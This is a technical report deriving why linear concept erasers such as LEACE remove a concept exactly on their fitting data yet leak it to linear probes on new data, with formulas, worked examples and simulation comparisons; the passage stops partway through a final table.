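# Finite-sample generalization of concept erasure: why an eraser can be exact on its fitting data and leak on new data

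## What a concept eraser guarantees, and for which data

Concept erasure techniques edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. A representation (also called an embedding or an activation) is the vector of d numbers that a model computes for an input. For example, the base version of the language model BERT turns a paragraph of text into 768 numbers. The chosen attribute is called the concept, written Z, and each example has a label for it, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. An eraser is a function that is fitted on labelled representations and can then be applied to any representation, labelled or not.

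Researchers test an eraser with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the concept from the erased representations. If the probe does no better than guessing, the erasure has worked, at least against probes of that kind. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, ran this test on GloVe word vectors. They ranked the words along the line from "she" to "he" and kept the 7,500 at each end. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% before erasure to 50.2% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

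One motive for erasing a concept is fairness. A program that guesses a person's profession from a short biography may rely on gender, and removing gender from the representation first prevents this. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used this task to test least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the eraser with the best-known guarantee. Another motive is privacy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, an invasive treatment that the recipients should not learn about. Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model was using an attribute, by removing the attribute and checking whether the model gets worse at some task. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better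 Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that such an experiment can mislead if the eraser also damages other information.

A deployed classifier processes records of people who were not in the eraser's fitting data, and a hospital may later release X-rays of new patients. In both cases, it matters whether the guarantee covers new data.

### Linear guardedness

The standard definition of successful removal is linear guardedness. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the d coordinates of x plus a constant, η(x) = aᵀx + b. A constant predictor gives the same output for every x, such as the share of positives. A loss is convex if its graph, plotted against the prediction, never rises above the line segment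 joining any two of its points. Squared error and logistic loss are both convex.

Belrose and colleagues proved that this property holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean representation. To see that equal means are enough, write μ₀ and μ₁ for the class means and suppose that both equal μ. For any linear predictor η and any convex loss L,

E[L(η(X), Z)] = E[ E[L(η(X), Z) | Z] ]

 ≥ E[ L(E[η(X) | Z], Z) ]

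 = E[ L(aᵀμ + b, Z) ].

The first line splits the average loss by class. The second applies Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) within each class. In the third, the average prediction in each class is aᵀμ + b, because the predictor is linear and both classes have mean μ. The result is the loss of a predictor that outputs aᵀμ + b for every input, so the linear predictor's loss is no lower than that of the best constant predictor.

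The converse also holds. If the class means differ, some linear predictor beats every constant under some convex loss, and squared error will do. Let p be the share of positives, Σ the covariance matrix of X, and c = Cov(X, Z) the cross-covariance, a vector that records how each coordinate varies with the label. The best constant prediction is p, with expected squared error p(1−p). Now add a small multiple of a linear score and predict p + ε cᵀ(x − μ). The expected squared error becomes

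p(1−p) − 2ε‖c‖² + ε² cᵀΣc,

which is below p(1−p) for any small enough positive ε, provided that c is not zero. And c is not zero when the class means differ, because

Cov(X, Z) = p(1−p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Given this identity, linear guardedness, equal class means and zero cross-covariance are equivalent. An eraser therefore only has to bring the mean difference, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero.

### How LEACE and its relatives remove the mean difference

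Plenty of maps bring the mean difference to zero. Sending every input to the same point would do it, and would destroy everything else in the representation too. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE is the one with the smallest expected squared change to the representation. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the representations from both classes. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of Σ, which rescales the representation so that every direction has equal variance. W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of W Cov(X, Z). For a binary concept, this space is the line along Wδ.

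The formula centres x and whitens it. P then projects the whitened vector onto the line along which the class means differ, W⁺ maps the projection back to the original units, and the formula subtracts the result from x. The shift by μ cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other, so after erasure the means differ by δ − W⁺PWδ. Wδ already lies on the line onto which P projects, so PWδ = Wδ. Undoing the whitening gives W⁺Wδ = δ, so the difference between the means is zero.

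When Σ is invertible and the concept is binary, the same map takes a form that shows more plainly what goes into it:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE moves each representation along δ and nowhere else. The covariance matrix settles how far each one moves.

Two simpler erasers also make the class means equal, though they generally change the representation more than LEACE does. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection, which subtracts from x its component along δ, that is, δ(δᵀx)/(δᵀδ). Apart from a constant shift, this is the LEACE map with the identity matrix in place of Σ, so it needs the class means but no covariance. Shao and colleagues proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix to find and delete the directions that vary most strongly with the label. With a single binary label and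 centred data, this matrix has one column, proportional to δ, so SAL deletes the same direction as mean projection.

### Population moments and sample moments

The proof works for expectations over any distribution, so the theorem holds for whichever distribution supplies the means and covariances (the moments). An eraser computed from the moments of the population, the full distribution from which examples are drawn, would also be exact for new examples.

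In practice nobody knows the population averages, so the person fitting the eraser computes averages over n labelled examples, the fitting sample. The theorem applies exactly to this sample because the sample is itself a distribution, with weight 1/n on each point. The guarantee is only approximate for held-out data, which are examples from the same population that were not used in the fit. He and colleagues write that guardedness holds on the fitting sample "but not automatically on unseen data".

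Shao and colleagues define the cross-covariance as a population expectation, but the first step of their algorithm replaces it with an average over n examples. Haghighatkhah and colleagues define the whole problem for a finite set of points.

The eraser is fitted to the sample mean difference δ̂ = δ + ξ, where δ is the population mean difference and ξ is sampling error. It reduces δ̂ to zero, but generally not δ. What remains of δ after erasure is the residual mean difference.

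A two-dimensional example shows the gap. Suppose that in the population the negatives average (0, 0) and the positives average (4, 0). The mean difference is δ = (4, 0), so the class means are the same in the second coordinate. We draw three examples of each class and fit LEACE on those six.

| Class | Representation | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | (3.4, −1.8) |
| 0 | (−1, 3) | (0.6, 3.8) |
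| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (5, 0) | (3, −1) |
| 1 | (2, 4) | (0.8, 3.4) |
| 1 | (5, 2) | (2.2, 0.6) |

The negatives in the sample average (0, 0), which matches their true mean. The positives average (4, 2), because the three sampled happen to have high second coordinates. So δ̂ = (4, 2) and ξ = (0, 2). Across the six points, the two coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so whitening only changes the scale, and LEACE deletes the direction of δ̂ just as mean projection would.

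After erasure, both classes in the sample have mean (2, 1), so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss on these six points than a constant guess. But the eraser is a fixed map, and it sends the population means (0, 0) and (4, 0) to (2, 1) and (2.8, −0.6). The remaining mean difference is (0.8, −1.6), with a length of about 1.8, compared with 4 before erasure. The eraser has removed only part of the difference in the first coordinate and has introduced a difference in the second, where the population had none. A probe could exploit this with the score −x₁ + 2x₂, which averages 0 for both classes on the erased fitting points but averages 0 for the negatives and −4 for the positives on new data.

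Six points are very few. The residual shrinks as the fitting sample grows relative to the number of dimensions, but with any finite sample it would be zero only by coincidence.

The guarantee also has a smaller limit, which the same six points illustrate: it covers expected loss but not accuracy. The rule "positive if −x₁ + 2x₂ is below −0.5" labels four of the six erased points correctly, while a constant guess gets three, even though the class means coincide. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassifications when they define guarding, acknowledge that, more generally, projecting out the difference of means works poorly when a few outliers pull a class mean away from most of its points. Training a probe to its optimum on the fitting sample with the logistic loss will not produce such a rule, because no linear score brings that loss below that of the best constant score. As He and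 colleagues note, the probe settles on a constant score. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive above a random negative (counting ties as half), is therefore exactly 0.5.

### What the software's own check tests

The README of *concept-erasure* (2023), EleutherAI's Python package that implements LEACE, includes a script that shows what "exact" means. The script generates 2,048 synthetic examples with 128 features and two classes, and fits a logistic regression to predict the class. It checks that the largest weight exceeds 0.1, so there is something to erase. Then it fits the eraser on those examples, applies it to the same examples, and trains a new logistic regression on the result with the same labels. Finally, it checks that every weight in the new regression is smaller than 0.0001.

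A logistic regression whose weights are all zero is a constant predictor, so this test checks linear guardedness numerically, with a small tolerance for solver error. It is a sensible way to test whether the code implements the formula. However, it uses only examples the eraser was fitted on, so the script would also pass with 200 examples, even though the estimate of the mean difference would be much worse. Published evaluations have often reused data in a similar way. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, observe that LEACE is certain to show zero leakage when the eraser and the probe are fitted on the same set, and they found that it leaks on unseen data.

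### Other ways a concept can leak

Finite-sample leakage is the concept information that a linear probe can still recover from new data because the eraser's moments were estimated from a sample. This definition assumes exact arithmetic and new data from the same distribution. With the dimension d fixed, the leakage shrinks as the fitting sample size n grows. Several other kinds of leakage can produce the same probe accuracies, but a larger fitting sample does not remove them.

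Leakage to nonlinear probes would remain even if the population moments were known exactly. *MANCE* (2026) explains that LEACE equalises the class means but can leave the classes with different variances, which a nonlinear probe can detect. An eraser can also leak when the distribution changes, because the moments used to fit it no longer describe the representations. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) discusses a case where the encoder keeps training after the LEACE fit, so private information can move into directions that the old eraser does not remove. A subgroup can cause a similar problem, since class means that agree over the whole population may still differ among patients with one diagnosis, for example.

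Rounding error can cause leakage even on the fitting sample. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) computed both the eraser and a closed-form linear probe in single precision, and the probe recovered the concept from erased image features with 83% to 96% accuracy. When they used double precision for both, accuracy was about 51%.

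## How error in the estimated class means leaves a residual

The leak comes from ξ, the sampling error in the estimated mean difference. The typical size of ξ depends on the number of dimensions, the number of fitting examples and the class balance. These three quantities are enough to estimate the leak before training a probe.

### The residual is the sampling error passed through the eraser

Write any affine eraser as r(x) = Ax + b, where A is a d × d matrix. The shift b moves both classes equally, so the population mean difference after erasure is Aδ. An eraser that is exact on its fitting sample makes the sample class means equal, so Aδ̂ = 0. Since δ̂ = δ + ξ,

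Aδ = A(δ̂ − ξ) = −Aξ.

This identity holds for any distribution and for every affine eraser that is exact on its fitting sample, including LEACE, mean projection and SAL.

In the six-point example, δ = (4, 0), ξ = (0, 2), and the matrix A has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). Then Aδ = (0.8, −1.6) and Aξ = (−0.8, 1.6), as the identity requires. The signs are opposite because the eraser overcorrects. It lowers the second coordinate of positives to cancel the sample's chance excess, so new positives, which have no such excess, end up too low.

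### How large the residual is

We assume that the n fitting examples are independent and that both classes have the same known covariance matrix, so only the estimated class means have sampling error. We use units in which this matrix is the identity, so within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In these units, LEACE is the same as mean projection, and A = I − P̂, where P̂ projects onto the line along δ̂. LEACE whitens with the covariance of all examples together, which also includes the spread between the two class means, but this extra term is a multiple of δ̂δ̂ᵀ and does not change the LEACE map.

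The sample contains np positives and n(1−p) negatives. In each coordinate, the average of the positives has variance 1/(np) and the average of the negatives has variance 1/(n(1−p)). The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

1/(np) + 1/(n(1−p)) = 1/(n p(1−p)).

Summing over the d coordinates gives the expected squared length of ξ, which is d/(n p(1−p)). *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) contains the one-sided version, in which one class mean is fixed and the other is estimated from N random examples with covariance Σ. The total variance of the difference is then tr(Σ)/N, or d/N in whitened units.

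An error along δ changes the length of the estimate but not its direction, and the eraser uses only the direction. The part of ξ that matters is perpendicular to δ. It has d − 1 coordinates, and its expected squared length is

τ = (d−1)/(n p(1−p)).

The estimate δ̂ is therefore the long side of a right triangle. One of the shorter sides runs along δ and has a length close to ‖δ‖, and the other is perpendicular to δ and has a length close to √τ. If θ is the angle between δ and δ̂, then sin²θ ≈ τ/(‖δ‖² + τ). The eraser deletes the component of δ that lies along δ̂ and leaves a vector of length ‖δ‖ sin θ, so

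‖Aδ‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² τ / (‖δ‖² + τ).

The approximation replaces random lengths with their typical values, which changes the result little when d is large. For Gaussian data with d = 768, the standard deviation of the squared perpendicular error is about 5% of its mean.

The residual always lies between ½ min(‖δ‖², τ) and min(‖δ‖², τ). When the concept is strong, with ‖δ‖² much larger than τ, the residual is close to τ and hardly depends on the concept's strength. This is because doubling δ doubles what the eraser has to remove but roughly halves the angle by which the eraser misses.

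When a concept is weak, with ‖δ‖² much smaller than τ, the estimate δ̂ is mostly noise. In hundreds of dimensions, a noise vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the eraser deletes an almost random direction and leaves nearly all of δ in place. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that noise accumulated in the estimated class means can also make a linear classifier no better than random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable.

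A steering vector is a direction, often a mean difference, that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. For each of 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares mean differences from subsets of increasing size with a reference computed from 500 pairs of activations, all from one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. The cosine of the angle between each mean difference and the reference generally rose with subset size, but at notably different rates across datasets. The formula predicts this, because the sample size needed for a given angle depends on how large ‖δ‖² is relative to the noise. But the reference is itself an estimate, so the comparison does not measure how far even the 500-pair mean difference is from the population direction.

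He et al. give a shorter version of this argument in an appendix. They also start from (I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)ξ, but they assume that δ is large compared with ξ, which gives a squared residual of (d−1)/(n p(1−p)). They call it an order-of-magnitude argument. Their value matches the fuller formula for strong concepts but is too high for weak ones.

### What an ideal linear reader could recover

To turn a residual into an AUROC, imagine an ideal linear reader: a linear score whose weights come from the exact population means and covariance of the erased data. For Gaussian classes, its scores follow two normal curves with equal variance, whose means lie ‖Aδ‖ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score has twice the variance of a single score, so

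AUROC = Φ(‖Aδ‖/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a strong concept, this becomes Φ(√(τ/2)), the reference value that He and colleagues use.

With d = 768, balanced classes and 1,000 fitting examples, τ = 767/250, or about 3.07, and the reference AUROC is 0.89. The AUROC falls to 0.65 with 10,000 examples and 0.55 with 100,000. Its excess over 0.5 shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so reaching 0.51 would take about 2.4 million examples.

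The same conversion can be inverted to get ‖δ‖ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) from the ideal reader's AUROC before erasure, and ‖δ‖ can then go into the full formula. The table shows the result for concepts of different strengths, again with d = 768 and balanced classes.

| Ideal AUROC before erasure | After, n = 1,000 | After, n = 10,000 | After, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
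| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Strong-concept limit | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In the first row, an eraser fitted on 1,000 examples is exact on those examples but achieves almost nothing on new data. With 100,000 examples, the rows nearly agree because every concept in the table is then strong relative to τ.

These figures are the same for all the one-direction erasers. LEACE, mean projection and SAL all delete δ̂, so their outputs differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, which an ideal linear reader can undo. This holds even when LEACE uses an estimated covariance. He and colleagues make a similar point about SPLINCE, an eraser that also preserves the covariance between the representation and a task label. SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE, so unregularised linear models retrained to their optimum make identical predictions from either eraser's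 output.

### Why a trained probe recovers less

A real probe must estimate the residual ρ = Aδ from its own labelled examples. This is the same estimation problem as the eraser's, but with a smaller mean difference. If the probe is trained on m new erased examples with the same class balance, its estimate is ρ + ξ′, where the new error ξ′ has mean squared length τ′ = (d−1)/(m p(1−p)).

If the probe scores examples along this estimated direction, the class means of the score differ by about ‖ρ‖², and the standard deviation within each class is about √(‖ρ‖² + τ′). The separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, falls from ‖ρ‖ to

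‖ρ‖² / √(‖ρ‖² + τ′).

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derived the corresponding result for linear discriminant analysis, the standard linear classifier for Gaussian classes with equal covariance. They let the dimension and the sample size grow in proportion. When the covariance is known and the classes are of equal size, estimating the means reduces the separation from Δ to Δ²/√(Δ² + y₁ + y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the ratios of the dimension to the number of examples in each class. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals τ′, apart from the difference between d and d − 1.

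Wang and Jiang show that when the classes differ in size, the estimated means also bias the classifier's threshold, which raises its overall error rate. This bias does not affect AUROC, which uses no threshold. A probe that must also estimate the covariance separates the classes even less well.

For a strong concept, where ‖ρ‖² is close to τ, the probe's squared separation simplifies to τ m/(n + m). A probe with as much data as the eraser gets half the squared separation of the ideal reader. With d = 768 and balanced classes, this probe's AUROC is about 0.81 at n = 1,000, 0.61 at n = 10,000 and 0.53 at n = 100,000. With only a quarter as many examples as the eraser, the probe's AUROC drops to 0.71, 0.57 and 0.52. This is why He and colleagues treat their reference value as a rough upper bound.

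In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated examples with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates and labelled an example positive when its first coordinate was at least zero. The concept therefore occupies exactly one direction, and deleting the first coordinate would remove it completely. They fitted mean projection on balanced samples of different sizes, then trained a logistic regression on 2,000 fresh examples and tested it on another 2,000.

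In this set-up, the class means of the first coordinate are about −0.80 and 0.80, so ‖δ‖² is about 2.55. The probe's own error is τ′ = 1,023/500, or about 2.05. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured AUROC.

| Fitting sample n | τ | Predicted squared residual | Predicted probe AUROC | Measured probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.9 | 2.40 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 4.09 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
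| 2,000 | 2.05 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With 2,000 or more fitting examples, the predictions are within about 0.01 of the measurements. With the smallest samples they are too low, partly because the formula assumes that each class is Gaussian with unit variance. In this simulation, each class is half of a bell curve along the first coordinate, with a variance of only 0.36, so the classes overlap less. This difference in overlap matters most when the eraser leaves that coordinate nearly intact.

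In this simulation, the concept occupies only one direction, and the AUROC of 0.75 after erasure is above chance only because that direction was estimated from too few examples. A researcher who saw only the AUROC might wrongly conclude that the concept occupies further directions that the eraser missed.

A weak concept can look erased when it is not, because a trained probe performs worse than the ideal reader. The concept in the first row of the earlier table has an ideal AUROC of 0.60, and its eraser was fitted on 1,000 examples. A probe trained on 1,000 other examples would reach about 0.52 both before and after erasure, so its low score afterward is not evidence that the eraser worked. A probe trained on 100,000 labelled examples could reach 0.59 on the erased data.

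### The rarer class sets the effective sample size

The sampling error in δ̂ adds up the errors in two averages, and the average over fewer examples has the larger error. Take n = 10,000 and d = 768 again, but let only 5% of the examples be positive. There are now 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, and

τ = 767 × (1/500 + 1/9,500) ≈ 1.61.

The reference AUROC rises from 0.65 with balanced classes, where τ is 0.31, to 0.82 with 500 positives. About 95% of τ in the second case comes from the positives, so even an unlimited supply of negatives would lower the reference AUROC only to 0.81.

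A balanced sample of 4n p(1−p) examples, here 1,900, would give the same τ. For a rare class, this equivalent size is roughly four times the number of rare examples, however large the full dataset is. Discarding negatives until the classes balance would be worse, because 500 examples of each class give τ = 3.07 and a reference AUROC of 0.89.

He and colleagues ran into this problem with their chest X-rays. They designed a variant of LEACE that equalises the class means separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. The fitting data contained thousands of images without a collapsed lung, but only about 100 of these showed a chest tube. With 100 positives in 768 dimensions, τ is at least 7.7, and the reference AUROC for a strong concept is about 0.97. Their linear attacker, trained on a quarter as many images as the eraser, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on the images without a collapsed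 lung.

### Concepts with more than two classes

To erase a concept with k classes, LEACE equalises the k class means. The differences between these means span at most k − 1 independent directions, and LEACE deletes all of them. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT's representations, which reduced the number of independent directions by 17.

The identity carries over to every pair of classes. Let μᵢ be the population mean of class i and eᵢ the sampling error in its estimate. The eraser makes all the sample means equal, so

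A(μᵢ − μⱼ) = −A(eᵢ − eⱼ).

If the concept is strong in all k − 1 directions, the expected squared length of this residual is about

(d − k + 1)(1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ),

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of fitting examples in the two classes. With k = 2, this is τ again. Deleting more directions also deletes the noise that lies along them, but 17 directions out of 768 make little difference.

The class sizes matter far more. Suppose that a tagged corpus contains 20,000 nouns, 10,000 verbs and 100 interjections. The eraser is exact for all 18 tags on its fitting sample, but on new data an ideal reader would still separate nouns from verbs with an AUROC of about 0.59, and interjections from nouns with about 0.97.

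An average over the whole dataset can hide the residual of a rare class. After erasure, the squared distances from each class mean to the overall mean, weighted by each class's share of the data, add up to about (k−1)(d−k+1)/n, whatever the class sizes. In a large corpus this total is small, even when a rare class remains easy to pick out.

A concept can also be strong in some directions and weak in others. The eraser may remove most of the difference between nouns and verbs but miss a small difference between two similar part-of-speech tags, because the sampling error is larger than that difference.

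### When the assumptions fail

The identity Aδ = −Aξ survives all of the failures below, but the size of ξ and the AUROC that it produces can change.

The strong-concept value τ is too high when ‖δ‖² is comparable to τ or smaller. The full formula corrects for this, and the squared residual in whitened units cannot exceed ‖δ‖².

If the classes have different covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁, no choice of units turns both into the identity. The expected squared length of ξ is then tr(Σ₁)/(np) + tr(Σ₀)/(n(1−p)), so a rare class adds more to this length if it is also widely spread. The reader's score also has a different variance in each class. *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers* (2021) gives the error rate of a linear classifier when the score has a separate mean and variance in each class. The AUROC formula becomes Φ(gap/√(σ₀² + σ₁²)), where the gap is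 the difference between the mean scores. In the example with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, doubling the positives' variance in every direction would raise τ from 1.61 to 3.15. The reference AUROC would rise only from 0.82 to 0.85, because the positives' scores would also be more spread out.

The residual formula uses only means and variances, but the conversion to AUROC also assumes that scores are normally distributed. For a strong concept, this assumption is often reasonable even if individual coordinates are far from normal. The residual points in an essentially random direction, so a score along it is a weighted sum of hundreds of coordinates, and such sums tend to be approximately normal unless a few coordinates dominate.

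Dependence between examples can do the most harm, because n then overstates the amount of independent data. CelebA, a dataset of face photographs that He and colleagues also used, has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, or about 20 per person. Photographs of one person resemble each other, so 20 of them give a less accurate estimate of the average face than photographs of 20 people would. If each person contributes g images, and two images of the same person have correlation c in some coordinate, the variance of a class mean in that coordinate grows by a factor of 1 + (g−1)c. With g = 20 and c = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 202,599 images estimate the mean only as precisely as about 19,000 independent ones would.

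This calculation applies to attributes that stay the same across a person's photographs. For an attribute that varies, such as smiling, the same person appears in both classes. That person's distinctive facial features then contribute to both class means, and much of their contribution cancels in the difference between the means.

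## How error in the estimated covariance enters, and what changes as d approaches n

So far this report has treated the covariance matrix as known, but in practice LEACE estimates it from the same n examples. With d = 768, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 768 for the mean difference. Even so, errors in the estimated covariance cause no additional leakage to an ideal linear reader. They do make the edit larger and noisier than necessary, which matters mainly when a frozen model uses the erased representations.

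### What the covariance does

For a binary concept, LEACE moves every representation along δ, so the only open choice is how far. Write that distance as a linear reading of x with weights h:

r(x) = x − δ · hᵀ(x − μ).

After erasure the class means differ by δ(1 − hᵀδ), so the concept is gone when hᵀδ = 1, meaning that the average reading hᵀx is exactly 1 higher for positives than for negatives. Many vectors h satisfy this condition. The expected squared edit is ‖δ‖² hᵀΣh, which is smallest when h = Σ⁻¹δ/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and this choice gives the LEACE formula. The covariance is therefore used only to choose the h whose reading has the least variance.

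In an appendix to *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. The class means differ only in X₂, so mean projection sets X₂ to zero. LEACE subtracts X₂ − X₁, which equals Z, from X₂, leaving X₁ in the second coordinate. The mean squared edit is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE. X₁ alone does not help predict Z, but it equals the part of X₂ that is independent of Z.

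The difference can be large in a real model. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, its loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which does not adjust for the covariance and also lacks LEACE's bias term. SAL's loss is higher than the 2.90 of a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency.

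### A wrong covariance still erases the fitting sample exactly

Suppose we replace the whitening matrix with any other invertible matrix W and let P project onto the line along Wδ̂. The earlier proof that LEACE makes the class means equal still holds, because it needs only that W⁻¹ undoes W. W could come from far too few examples, another dataset or a random number generator, and a probe trained on the erased fitting sample would still fail to predict the class.

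The six points from the first section show what a bad W changes. There, δ̂ = (4, 2) and the true difference was δ = (4, 0). The sample covariance was a multiple of the identity, so LEACE treated both coordinates equally. Now suppose W triples the second coordinate.

| | LEACE | Wrong W |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean difference after erasure | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean squared edit on the six points | 5.3 | 13.4 |
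| Population mean difference after erasure | (0.8, −1.6) | (2.8, −0.6) |
| The same difference, measured by the score x₁ − 2x₂ | 4 | 4 |

Using the wrong matrix more than doubles the size of the edit and makes the residual vector longer. Both erasers still move points only along δ̂, and the score x₁ − 2x₂ is constant in that direction. Both therefore preserve this score for every point and remove all other information, so a linear reader gets the same information from either output.

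In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which introduced SPLINCE, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters proved more generally that erasers that delete the same direction lead to the same predictions when a linear model is retrained without regularisation, provided that the loss has a unique minimum. They also note that the predictions generally differ if the model is retrained with a penalty on large weights or is not retrained at all. Error in the estimated covariance can therefore do harm in experiments that edit the activations of a frozen language model.

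The argument needs W to be invertible, or at least to keep all of δ̂. When the sample covariance is singular, LEACE uses the pseudoinverse. This is safe because the class means of the fitting sample cannot differ in a direction in which the sample does not vary. Rounding small but nonzero eigenvalues down to zero is less safe, because any part of δ̂ in the discarded directions then survives erasure, even on the fitting sample.

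### LEACE as a regression on the label

The reading hᵀ(x − μ) is a rescaled guess at the label. An ordinary least-squares regression of Z on X predicts

ẑ(x) = p + βᵀ(x − μ), with β = Σ⁻¹Cov(X, Z) = p(1−p)Σ⁻¹δ.

The regression's R², the share of the label's variance that it explains, is p(1−p)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Dividing βᵀ(x − μ) by R² gives exactly LEACE's reading, so

r(x) = x − δ · (ẑ(x) − p)/R².

LEACE predicts the label by least squares, divides the prediction by R², and subtracts the class shift in proportion to the result. Without the division, it would remove only a fraction R² of the shift, because the average prediction for positives exceeds the average for negatives by R² rather than 1.

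If the true label z of each example is available, no guess is needed. EleutherAI derived the smallest possible edit for this case and named it oracle LEACE:

r(x, z) = x − δ(z − p).

With balanced classes, this edit moves every positive example by −δ/2 and every negative example by +δ/2. Its mean squared size is p(1−p)‖δ‖². For ordinary LEACE, the mean squared size is p(1−p)‖δ‖²/R², which is larger by a factor of 1/R² because the label has to be predicted from the features. On the six points, the in-sample R² is 0.94, and the mean squared size is 5.0 for this edit and 5.3 for LEACE.

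Oracle LEACE also relies on an estimated mean difference, and on new data it can do worse than ordinary LEACE. A new positive loses (1−p)δ̂ and a new negative gains pδ̂, so the class means end up differing by δ − δ̂ = −ξ. The whole sampling error becomes a class difference, however weak the concept was. With d = 768, balanced classes, 1,000 fitting examples and a concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.60, ordinary LEACE leaves the AUROC at 0.60, while oracle LEACE, applied to new examples with their true labels, raises it to 0.89. Ordinary LEACE cannot raise the AUROC of an ideal linear reader, because its output is a fixed linear function of x plus a constant. EleutherAI suggests oracle LEACE for research in which the labels of all inputs are known. In that setting, one can fit it on the same inputs it will edit, which removes the problem.

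### How overfitting becomes leakage

In the regression view, finite-sample leakage is a result of overfitting. A regression with d free coefficients fits some of the noise in its sample, so its in-sample R² (R̂²) is too high. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which the features and the outcome are independent and the true R² is zero. R̂² is then typically about 0.05 with 20 examples per feature, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. *ExplainIt!* (2019) notes that R̂² follows a beta distribution when there is no relation. These values hardly vary from sample to sample; with 1,000 examples and 500 features, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

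When there is a real relation, the regression finds it and also absorbs about d/n of the remaining variance:

R̂² ≈ R² + (1 − R²)d/n.

LEACE divides by this inflated figure. On the fitting sample that is the right thing to do, because there the average predictions for the two classes really do differ by R̂². On new data the absorbed noise does not recur, and they differ by only about R². The share of the class shift that LEACE removes from new data is therefore about

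R² / (R² + (1 − R²)d/n).

For a concept with R² = 0.5 and ten examples per dimension (d/n = 0.1), R̂² is about 0.55 and the share, R²/R̂², is about 0.91. With two examples per dimension (d/n = 0.5), R̂² rises to about 0.75 and the share falls to 0.67.

This is the leak from the previous section in another form. In units where the within-class covariance is the identity, R²/(1 − R²) = p(1−p)‖δ‖². Substituting this into the share gives ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + d/(n p(1−p))), which is ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + τ) apart from the difference between d and d − 1. The earlier calculation assumed a known covariance and attributed the whole leak to error in the class means. This one also estimates the covariance and gives the same result, because error in the estimated covariance changes the reading at random and, for Gaussian classes, is as likely to raise the share as to lower it.

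LEACE subtracts 0.67 of δ̂, which contains the sampling error ξ as well as the true difference δ. New data therefore keep a third of δ and acquire 0.67 of ξ with its sign reversed. With R² = 0.5, balanced classes and d/n = 0.5, the squared residual is 1.33, of which 0.44 comes from the remaining part of δ and 0.89 from the sampling error.

The difference between the classes' mean readings on held-out labelled examples estimates the share. On the fitting sample, this difference is exactly 1.

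### Many examples per dimension

The table shows one concept, with R² = 0.5 and balanced classes, at increasing values of d/n. An ideal linear reader has an AUROC of 0.92 before erasure. The last column gives the largest factor by which the eraser can lengthen a vector, in units where the within-class covariance is the identity.

| d/n | In-sample R² | Share of shift removed on new data | Ideal AUROC after erasure | Largest stretch |
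|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
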